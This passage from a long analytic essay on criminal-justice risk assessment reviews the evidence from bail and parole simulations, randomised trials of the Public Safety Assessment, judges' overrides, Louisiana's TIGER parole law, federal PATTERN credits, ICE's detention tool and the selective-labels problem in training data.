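Under this view, some people will suffer attacks that officials saw coming. If the man with the 50% risk has done nothing wrong so far, the police can watch him or warn his likely victim, but they can't hold him. Defenders of this view have to accept such attacks, and officials will foresee more of them as prediction improves.

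### Where the positions part

Cost-benefit release and the parity principle are largely compatible. A cost-benefit analysis that counts a defendant's suffering in full gives almost the same risk threshold for him as for a visitor to the motor vehicle office, and Mayson helped develop both arguments. The parity principle also doesn't conflict with Slobogin's sentencing scheme, which applies only after conviction.

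The sharpest disagreement about pretrial detention is whether a high enough risk can ever justify it by itself. Mayson thinks it can, while Duff thinks it can't, at least for a responsible adult. More accurate scores would not resolve this disagreement. At today's accuracy, though, the two would agree about most defendants, because so few have a risk anywhere near a defensible threshold.

After conviction, the main dispute is over desert, or how much punishment a person deserves. The threshold rule would free a murderer one year into his sentence if he were almost certain never to kill again, while Slobogin would hold him for at least nine more years. The rule might keep a burglar in prison if he were still likely to commit a serious assault after three years there, but Slobogin's sentencing range for burglary would have ended by then.

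Someone who rejects detention for predicted acts could accept the murderer's ten years as punishment. Slobogin's armed robber is a harder case. If he is still in prison in year five because of a high score, while a low-risk robber was released after three, it is unclear whether the state is punishing him for the robbery or detaining him for a predicted crime. If the robbery deserves ten years, he is serving his sentence and the other man was released early. If it deserves three, he has been held for the last two years only because of his score.

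## Do officials decide better when they see a score?

In most places a risk score is only advice, so a tool can forecast well and still change very little.

Some researchers simulate what would have happened if officials had followed a model. Others run field studies, which compare what officials did with and without a score. The simulated gains are large, but the gains in field studies are mostly small or too small to detect.

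### Replaying New York's bail decisions

In the best-known simulation, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases. *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

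Bail suits this kind of comparison because the law lets judges consider only the defendant's risk. A bail judge who jails a low-risk defendant has therefore probably misjudged the risk, whereas a sentencing judge who does the same might think the crime deserves jail.

The harder problem, called *selective labels*, is that researchers can see conduct after release only for people whom a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this by using New York's more or less random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can set aside the 10 the model rates riskiest and count the failures among the remaining 80. Because both judges drew from the same pool of defendants, fewer failures in this group than among the strict judge's 80 would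 mean that the model's ratings were a better guide to whom to jail than the strict judge's decisions. The method can't show how the 10 people jailed by the lenient judge would have behaved, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them.

The strict judges were poor at choosing which additional people to jail, picking them from across the whole range of predicted risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and jailing low-risk people who faced serious ones.

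An earlier bail simulation, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), reached a similar result with much simpler rules. Some judges in its data released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. For nearly every judge, some statistical rule would have released more people, with fewer of them missing court. This result depends more on assumptions, because the study used a model to estimate how defendants who got bail would have behaved without it.

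### A parole board that already had a score

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, ran a similar comparison for the New York State Parole Board, which granted about 20% of applications between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model on 4,168 men the board had released, using 91 facts about each, then ranked everyone who had a hearing by predicted risk. The men the board denied had much the same spread of predicted risk as the men it released. If the predictions were right for everyone, the board could have released 80% of applicants without raising the share of released men arrested within three years, whether for any offence or for a violent felony.

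The method used for bail doesn't work well for parole. If even the most lenient commissioner grants parole to only 40% of applicants, nobody can see how the other 60% would behave if released. Laqueur and Copus instead looked for men whom the board had turned down but who got out anyway.

In the study, 6,784 people left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted that 9% of them would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, but 11.7% were, a rate 30% higher than predicted. Its predictions for arrests of any kind were about right.

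A second check used data from 2017, when the board raised its release rate to 31% after bad publicity and a change of members. The model predicted that 15% of the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole gap came from men whom the earlier board would have denied, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

Laqueur and Copus also looked at the next hearings of men the board had turned down. The model predicted that 20% of them would get parole, and 24% did. If the board had been turning men down because of warning signs missing from the records, those men should have done worse than the model predicted.

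To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus then assumed that every denied man was twice as risky as predicted. Even so, they estimate that the board could have released 49% of applicants, more than double the real figure, with no rise in arrest rates. (The check on expired sentences can't cover men whose maximum is life, so the assumption is less well tested for them.)

The extra releases would have meant more arrests, because the calculation holds constant the *rate* of arrest among released men, which was about a third. Of every 100 applicants, the board released 20, and about 7 of them had a new arrest. Releasing 49 with the same arrest rate would mean about 16 men with new arrests. Most of the extra men would have left prison eventually, so some of those arrests might only have come earlier, but the public would still have borne more risk in the meantime. Alternatively, the board could have released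 the same number of men but chosen those with the lowest predicted risk. On the same cautious assumption, this could have cut the arrest rate from 33% to 17%, and the rate of violent felony arrests from 6% to 3%.

The board already had COMPAS scores when it made these decisions, having adopted the tool after a 2011 law required it to focus on rehabilitation and risk. Its decisions are easier to explain as judgments about the crime than as predictions of risk. Of the men it released after a conviction for second-degree murder, only about 1% were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board seems to have held murderers to a much stricter standard than their risk justified. Laqueur and Copus can't tell whether it misjudged the risk, wanted more punishment or feared bad press. But New York law also requires commissioners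 to weigh the seriousness of the crime, so policy, rather than a forecasting mistake, probably explains much of the gap.

### Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Virginia

Field studies let researchers observe how working courts and boards use the advice. The most encouraging comes from Pennsylvania, where the parole board received machine-learning forecasts of whether each prisoner would be arrested again, and whether it would be for a violent crime. Richard Berk's *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) used something close to a natural randomised experiment to test how the forecasts affected decisions. The overall release rate apparently did not change, but the mix of people released did. Berk then used a regression discontinuity design, a method that compares people just either side of a boundary, and concluded that on balance the forecasts reduced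 rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crime. We would expect these results if the board had used the forecasts to choose better, though they come from only one board.

Kentucky's results were more disappointing. In 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

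The initial rise may have had little to do with better prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before June 2011. The new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Albright compared those cases with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by 50%. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy made them look. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

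Albright's explanation is that the tool protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on the tool's advice and the person commits a crime, the judge can point to the advice. This fits the results, but judges may also have complied because they took the recommendation as what the state wanted. Some evidence from elsewhere supports the idea that public criticism matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial barely changed.

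Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool at sentencing to help judges identify low-risk people they could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the tool, but it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that some judges used the tool far more than others and that they disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing.

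### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Wisconsin and Utah give the cleanest evidence about bail. In both, judges' files included the PSA only in randomly selected cases.

Random assignment also solves much of the selective labels problem. Nobody can count the defendants who got cash bail but would have behaved well without it. But the total number of defendants who would behave well if released should be about the same in both groups. If judges with the PSA release more of these defendants without cash bail, they must be setting it unnecessarily for fewer, so researchers can compare the groups without knowing the total.

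The Wisconsin trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA made the decision it recommended about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that when a judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher. Following the recommendation every time would have led judges to impose cash bail more often.

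Judges in the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four counties, were much harsher than the tool. Imai and colleagues report that even with the PSA in the file, judges set cash bail against its advice in 46% of all cases. That is about 72% of the cases where the PSA advised release. Judges who didn't see the PSA set cash bail in about 80% of such cases, so seeing the advice changed roughly one in twelve of these decisions. Where the tool advised against simple release, seeing it made almost no difference.

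The trial's published percentages can be turned into counts. "Released" here means the judge didn't require cash bail, though some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons.

| Per 1,000 defendants in Utah | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest within two years | 161 | 206 |
| Released, new arrest within two years | 22 | 30 |
| Cash bail | 817 | 764 |

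For every 1,000 defendants, the PSA led judges to release about 45 more people who were not arrested again and about 8 more who were. Among everyone in the trial, including those given cash bail, about 16% were arrested again when judges didn't see the PSA and 17% when they did. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, though the trial can't rule out a real rise of about two percentage points.

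The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah, although the scores work the same way in both places. Local matrices can differ and judges have different habits, so a finding that the PSA increases or reduces cash bail may reflect the place more than the score.

### Scoring both decisions

In Utah, the increase of eight people who were released and then arrested again is hard to interpret, because cash bail might not have prevented those arrests. To address this, Imai and colleagues propose a *triage score*, which sorts defendants by what would happen under each decision the judge could make.

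| Type of defendant | If released | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens if a defendant is released. It therefore cannot separate preventable defendants, whom cash bail would keep from being arrested, from hopeless ones, who would be arrested either way. It also cannot separate safe defendants, who would not be arrested either way, from the backlash group, who would be arrested only if given cash bail. Cash bail burdens safe and hopeless defendants without preventing any arrests.

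Nobody can observe a person's type, since a judge can't both release someone and set bail. But some of the arithmetic is still possible. Call the chance of a new arrest *r₀* if the defendant is released and *r₁* if he gets cash bail. The preventable and hopeless groups together make up *r₀*, and the backlash and hopeless groups together make up *r₁*. Subtracting one from the other removes the hopeless group:

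**preventable − backlash = r₀ − r₁.**

Suppose *r₀* is 30% and *r₁* is 20% for some group of defendants. Bail might prevent an arrest for 10% of them and cause none, or it might prevent an arrest for 25% and cause one for 15%. We can't use the data to tell these cases apart, but the net effect is 10 percentage points in both. Imai and colleagues limit the weights that users can assign so that the calculation never depends on the unknowable split between arrests prevented and arrests caused.

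The researchers estimate how well judges did with and without the PSA under many different views of how much harm bail and crime do. They don't build a triage score that a court could use. Their estimates require knowing everything that might have led a judge to treat two defendants differently. This is more realistic in Utah than in most places, because judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements.

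The more weight a user gives to the harm of cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA rate as better, as expected when the tool is more lenient than the judges. For many other sets of values, the data don't show which is better. As the paper acknowledges, with only two options and two outcomes, the method is equivalent to an ordinary weighing of harms.

### Why the simulated gains shrink

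Officials in the Utah trial rejected most of the advice to release, whereas a simulation assumes that they follow the model every time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. In a laboratory study they describe, people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. The two authors also review an analysis that pooled 22 studies and found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending where officials used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

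The tools also differ. The large gains in New York come from machine-learning models that can combine many facts in complicated ways, so a judge who perfectly followed a simple points score like the PSA would not get Kleinberg's results.

Judges' departures from the advice also follow patterns. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that being young, married or employed predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. The racial pattern is worrying and may reflect bias. Youth raises a risk score but is also a traditional reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old because he is less to blame hasn't made a forecasting error, and a more accurate score would give that judge no reason to change. Yet the same decision would count as a mistake in a simulation that measures only crime and prison terms. Stevenson and Doleac's own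 simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending.

The effect of the advice faded in both Virginia and Kentucky, so an evaluation in the first few months may make a tool look considerably more effective than it will be later. These studies suggest that judges trust the advice too little, at least when it comes from simple scores they have used for years. Critics often worry about the opposite problem, *automation bias*, which is the habit of trusting a computer too readily.

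### Do overrides help?

Defenders of human discretion argue that overrides improve on the score because judges have information the tool doesn't use. A judge may know that a defendant has just lost his home or found a place in a treatment programme, and neither is among the tool's nine facts.

Most judges don't decide better when they see a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges often overrode a risk tool. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct even if she predicts it perfectly. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct expected from releasing the 70% with the lowest scores.

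Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For defendants below a given score, they plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against the share that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone.

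The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random. But the remaining 10% did better than the tool, so some judges can improve on a score.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for people who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. Worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race,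 and better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These contrasts are plausible, but the study had only 62 judges, so the best tenth is about six people.

A study of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, gives another reason to doubt that overrides mostly reflect careful attention to the individual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of rules about such things as age and earlier warrants could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of them. But magistrates refused a personal bond, which allows release without paying, in 82.5% of the cases, so always refusing would also match most decisions. The percentages also leave out cases that no good rule could explain.

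More troubling, two magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, while a single magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. It is hard to see why they would disagree so consistently about this age group if both were responding to the details of each case.

Yet the unexplained cases, which made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's decisions, support keeping some discretion. Manchanda and colleagues checked the hearing records for a sample of them. Every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county that the data left out, or a detail that came up at the hearing. A score calculated from the same data would have missed these facts too. The study has no data on what the defendants did next, so it can't show that the magistrates used the facts well. But a magistrate who notices that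 the record is wrong has a good reason to depart from a score based on it.

Courts might therefore do better to restrict some overrides than to ban or allow them all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Ashesh Rambachan, who used the New York bail data to estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with a model's only where those mistakes occurred improved results across the range of weights he considered for jailing people and for misconduct. Replacing every decision improved results for only some of those weights.

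## What happens when the law lets the score decide?

Officials often ignore a risk score that is only advisory. A legislature can respond by giving a rating a fixed legal consequence that applies even if officials disagree with it. Congress did this for federal prisoners' time credits in 2018, and Louisiana did it for parole in 2024. In immigration detention, the agency changed what its own tool could recommend, without any new law.

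### A rating that cancels the hearing

Before August 2024, Louisiana's parole board could give whatever weight it liked to a prisoner's rating on TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), the state's risk assessment tool. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions a prisoner must now meet for parole, including a low-risk rating from a validated tool. He must also have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, completed 100 hours of pre-release classes if the prison offers them, finished any drug treatment he needs, and either earned a high school equivalency certificate or taken a course in literacy, basic education or job skills. Even then, every member of the panel must vote for parole.

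Four of the conditions depend on what a prisoner does in prison, but he can meet all four and still fail the one on risk. An investigation by ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News found that TIGER does not count rehabilitation. Its factors include crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some would not qualify for parole anyway.

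TIGER's developers designed it partly to show who needed the most help. In 2017 the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal funding agency, awarded about $1 million to test it, along with individual plans for returning home, on 1,000 people at moderate to high risk. A moderate rating could therefore bring someone extra support, but it now also makes that person ineligible for parole.

Louisiana State University (LSU), where a sociologist and a lawyer developed TIGER, was promoting the tool as a guide to parole decisions three years before the law. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter, because it rated many more people low risk than the crude 13-question form it replaced.

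The same article reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate but doesn't define accuracy. About 42% of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, TIGER does much better than that. But up to one in five of its predictions would still be wrong, and the parole board can no longer correct a mistaken moderate or high rating.

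### Two men with the same score

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when he lost his chance of parole. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and had a hearing set for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate TIGER rating made him ineligible. After a drug conviction in 1994, he had violated parole by drinking and staying out past curfew. ProPublica reports that such violations weigh heavily in the score.

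Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal record, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. Prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. A board member asked him whether TIGER might be wrong about him, and Allen said he thought it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole.

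Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong, since many people rated moderate will never reoffend. But the board had evidence that TIGER lacked. The prison's warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after he had earned all the time off he could, so he was not studying for the reward. A form that only counted completed courses would not have shown this.

Louisiana limited overrides in only one direction. The board can't release anyone rated moderate or high risk, but it can refuse anyone rated low. Defenders of the law could reasonably argue for limiting overrides because boards also release people who go on to commit crimes, and because officials who overrule a score usually do worse than the score, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. But the large gains in the simulations of bail and parole depended on releasing low-risk people whom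 officials were holding, which the Louisiana law doesn't require.

### Did the score cause the fall in paroles?

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said it would make the system more efficient. He said the board was getting so many unrealistic petitions that the most deserving prisoners had to wait. Governor Jeff Landry argued that early release was returning unreformed, violent criminals to Louisiana's neighbourhoods, and the board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said Landry's reforms would improve public safety.

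ProPublica answers McMath by pointing out that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a board that hears fewer cases can still have a long queue. The results after the law passed are a better test. If the new conditions had removed mainly hopeless petitions, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. According to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026), 48% of hearings ended in parole in the two years before Landry took office in January 2024. In 2025, the first full year under the new conditions, 29% did.

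The unanimous-vote requirement probably explains part of that drop. Suppose each of three members would vote for release in 60% of cases, independently of the others. A majority would favour release in 65% of cases, but all three would agree to it in only 22%. Real members hear the same evidence and tend to agree more often, so the true effect is smaller. Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20, got a hearing in July 2025 and was denied release because one member, Steve Prator, voted against him. Prator had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery.

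The number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect in August 2024, but most of the fall came before August. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows 71 paroles granted in 2024. Even if the board had granted all 71 before August, that would have been about ten a month, less than a third of the 2023 rate. Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and the new members are a more likely cause of the early fall than the score, because the law was not yet in force.

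The effect of the score alone is harder to measure. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. Those hearings would have led to seven or eight paroles a month at the grant rate from before Landry took office, or about five at the 2025 rate. The number of paroles lost is probably higher, because other people with moderate or high ratings may never have been given a hearing date.

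Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, gives other reasons for the decline. Reforms in 2017 made more people eligible for parole, and after the board released many of them, a larger share of those left were serving time for violent or sexual offences. The share of prisoners convicted of violent offences did rise, from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025. But a rise spread over 13 years can't explain the sudden fall in 2024.

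### Released later, with or without a hearing

Another problem with the public safety argument is that a person whom the score bars from parole may still have to be released early on "good time", the days that state law takes off a sentence for good behaviour. The board has no say in that release. In 2025 it began reviewing these people's files to decide whether they needed special conditions of supervision.

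For these people, the law mostly postpones release. It can prevent crimes they would have committed between the date the board might have freed them and the date they leave anyway. That could be a benefit if the gap is several years and the risk is high, but the benefit is much less clear for a nearly blind man of 70. Prison also costs far more than parole, at about $37,000 a year for a state prisoner compared with $2,200 for someone on parole, according to Verite News.

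According to the board's own figures, about 23% of the people it released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. These figures don't suggest that parole was a major source of crime. They also don't show that parole itself reduces reoffending, because the board chose people it thought were safe. But they do suggest that the old board, which wasn't bound by a score, chose reasonably well.

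The rule applies mainly to people already in prison, because a companion law abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed from 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034. Much of that growth would presumably come from abolishing parole, not from the score.

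Some legal scholars think that applying the score to people sentenced under the old rules may violate the Constitution's ban on increasing punishments retroactively. Still, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) kept the low-risk condition and extended the required period of good conduct from 12 months to 36 for several other groups, such as some people serving life sentences. It also created a separate parole route for people facing deportation. This route requires the approval of the governor and the district attorney but lists no risk rating among its conditions, so people with high scores can get a hearing through it.

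### A score that changes the pace

In federal prisons, a PATTERN rating affects how fast an eligible person earns time credits. The usual rate is 10 days of credit for every 30 days, but people rated minimum or low risk twice in a row earn 15. At the higher rate, it takes two years instead of three to earn 365 days of credit.

The first 365 days of credit bring forward supervised release, when a person leaves custody but must still report to a probation officer. Any further credit brings forward a move to a halfway house or home confinement. Both count as custody, but they allow a person to take a job and see family.

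For people at medium or high risk, the federal rule is closer to Louisiana's. They earn credits at the slower rate but can't use them unless the warden and other officials approve a petition. GAO found in its January 2026 audit that the Federal Bureau of Prisons had approved 36 of 304 petitions over two years, all from people rated medium. About 25,000 people with medium or high ratings were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024, so very few had petitioned.

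The low approval rate is not surprising, because the warden must find that the person is unlikely to reoffend, and most men rated medium on the general scale do reoffend. The bureau also requires three years of clear conduct and completion of at least one residential programme if staff have recommended one.

The big difference from Louisiana is that a PATTERN score can fall. The man in the earlier example went from high to low risk in three years. If his offence qualified, he would have earned about a year of credits by then, and his new rating would let him use them without a petition. Under Louisiana's rule, his courses and treatment would have met several of the other conditions for parole but would not have changed his risk rating.

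### Credits without courses

Being able to lower a risk score helps people only if staff recalculate it. GAO found that the bureau reassessed nearly everyone at least once a year, as the law requires. The bureau's own policy calls for a reassessment every 180 days, or every 90 days in the last year before release. Staff met that schedule for 70% to 79% of first reassessments, and less often for later ones. They mostly blamed the computer system, which sometimes failed to record an assessment when they pressed the button to run it.

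A low-risk person waiting for a second low rating can lose five days of credit for every 30 days of delay. The bureau had planned to fix this in September 2023 by running the assessments automatically each month. By December 2025, it did not expect to start that work until it had replaced its main records system, which it hoped to do in September 2026.

The First Step Act describes the credits as a reward for taking part in programmes and activities. In practice, the bureau gives them to eligible people who have reached their assigned prison, filled in the required self-assessments, not refused a recommended programme and met certain other conditions. People can therefore earn credits and leave early without taking a class. More than 23% of the prisoners GAO examined completed no programme or activity between 2022 and 2024.

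Making credits depend on attendance would punish people for the bureau's shortages. Prisons often lack the staff and classrooms to run enough courses, and 10 of the 16 people whose files GAO read had spent more than two years on at least one waiting list. The record-keeping is harder to defend. Staff at one prison said they generally didn't record refusals because they didn't want people to lose credits, while staff at other prisons did record them. Two people who turn down the same course can therefore earn different amounts of credit depending on where they are held.

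The policy also changes the incentive to take courses. A person already at low risk earns the same credits whether or not he takes them. Someone at medium risk has more reason to enrol, because he needs a lower score to use his credits, but only 10 of the bureau's 48 approved programmes and one of its 73 activities lower the score. Taking courses mainly to lower a score should therefore be most common in those 11 and among people just above the low-risk cutoff.

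### When a low score is not enough

GAO also checked whether people got the early moves they had earned. Of those due for early supervised release between March and December 2024, 98% had all their credits applied. But of the 29,934 people who could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement in the same period, 21,190 (71%) did not get the full benefit. Some moved late, and others were still in prison at the end of the year.

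Nearly all of these people had low or minimum ratings, so their scores were not the obstacle. The most likely reason for the gap between the two results is that moving someone to a halfway house requires a free bed, while supervised release takes little more than a new date. Staff at all four prisons GAO visited said the shortage of beds was the main problem, though officials who manage the placements said there was no significant backlog nationally. Until October 2024, staff also planned each move using a release date that didn't count the credits the person would still earn, so they often started the paperwork too late.

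GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), a second audit published in February, found that the bureau doesn't know how many people in its prisons could already have moved, because it has no readily available record of when each person becomes eligible. The bureau also paid halfway houses late about 70% of the time in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Some operators had to borrow money to pay staff, and one representative said the late payments had made some reluctant to bid for new contracts. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced in September that a new office would oversee the credits, but the bureau still can't move people unless there are beds for them.

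Immigration detention is a starker example of officials not acting on a low score. By 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a computer tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to rate how likely people facing deportation were to flee or endanger the public. The tool then recommended detention or release, and an officer made the decision. In 2017 ICE removed release from the possible recommendations. The tool could still rate a person low risk for both flight and danger, but it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

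*Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a lawsuit against ICE's New York office, revealed a drop in releases of people with low ratings. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people it rated low risk for both flight and danger. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released about 3%. Both figures cover only people rated low risk, so an influx of more dangerous people can't easily explain the drop. The altered tool was probably not the whole cause either, because officers could still release people without its recommendation. The judge found it likely that the office had adopted an unlawful policy of refusing release, and ordered it to consider each person individually.

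Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed the change, because its AUC would have been the same even if ICE had detained everyone. Similarly, Louisiana's board could deny release to everyone TIGER rated low risk, even if TIGER predicted perfectly.

The remedies differ too. Federal prisoners with low scores need more halfway house places and better records, while the people ICE held in New York needed officials who were willing to release them. Alexander needs a score that can fall. Louisiana's law requires only a "validated" tool approved by the head of the corrections department, and the legislature's summary does not name TIGER. So the department could probably act without the legislature and adopt a version that counts age, treatment and conduct in prison.

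## How do release decisions distort the data the scores learn from?

If Louisiana adopted a new version of TIGER, its developers would have to fit it to records of people who had already left prison, and earlier release decisions shape those records. For example, the state can no longer produce cases like Alonzo Allen's, because the parole board can't release anyone with a moderate rating.

The data are distorted in other ways besides gaps like this. Police and parole officers influence what is recorded as reoffending, and a risk rating can change how a person behaves in prison and after release.

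### Mistakes that leave no record

The court has a record of the mistake when a judge releases someone whom police arrest a month later, but it has no such record when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers encountered this selective labels problem in the bail simulations.

Suppose 100 defendants come before a court, and 24 of them would be arrested again if released. The table compares releasing 60 of the defendants with a stricter policy of releasing 40.

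| | Release 60 | Release 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest (on record) | 12 | 6 |
| Jailed, would have had no new arrest (no record) | 28 | 42 |
| All mistakes | 40 | 48 |

In the records, the stricter policy halves the number of failures and cuts the failure rate among released people from 20% to 15%. It also jails 14 more people who would not have failed if released, but no record will identify them.

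A tool fitted to these records lacks the same information. From the 60 people released under the first policy, it would estimate an arrest rate of 20%, though the rate for all 100 is 24%. The judge in this example was slightly better than chance at spotting who would reoffend, so the score is too low for the people in jail. A judge who jailed people for bad reasons could cause the opposite error. Either way, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, the model estimates how people behave once an official has judged them safe, which is not what officials are asking.

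*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that a jailed defendant appears in court because officers bring him, so his appearance reflects the decision to jail him and not his reliability. If a developer counted such appearances as successes, the score would learn to rate the defendants judges trusted least as the most dependable.

This problem affects PATTERN much less. The federal system has abolished parole, so most federal prisoners leave around the end of their sentences regardless of their perceived risk, and researchers can see what they do after release. Selective labels matter most where an official's opinion of the risk decides who gets out, as in bail and discretionary parole.

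### What lenient judges and expired sentences can show

Comparing lenient and strict judges recovers some of the missing outcomes. This works only if cases are assigned nearly at random and the judge affects a defendant's conduct only through the decision to release. A lenient judge who also orders weekly drug tests would violate the second assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts a decision without otherwise affecting the outcome.

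Even when both assumptions hold, the method can't show how people would have behaved if even the most lenient official kept them in custody. If the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 have a new arrest, the arrest rate had all 100 been released must be between 18% and 28%, depending on how the other ten would have behaved. If the most lenient parole commissioner releases 40 of 100 prisoners and 8 have a new arrest, the range is 8% to 68%, which is nearly useless.

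That is why Laqueur and Copus tested their New York model on men the board had turned down who later left prison when their sentences ended. The test assumes that a man's risk didn't change much between his last hearing and his release. This seems reasonable, because the typical gap was only about nine months and men who waited longer were no less likely to be arrested. The model ranked these men less accurately, with an AUC of 0.72 for any arrest, compared with 0.79 among men the board had released.

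Other repairs rely on guesses about the missing outcomes. One approach gives extra weight to released people who resemble those in jail, but it fails when almost no one like them is released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes another, which records defendants as failures if judges consistently refuse to release them. That works only if judges are right when they agree. If most judges give too much weight to an out-of-state address, this method would record defendants as failures because of the judges' mistake.

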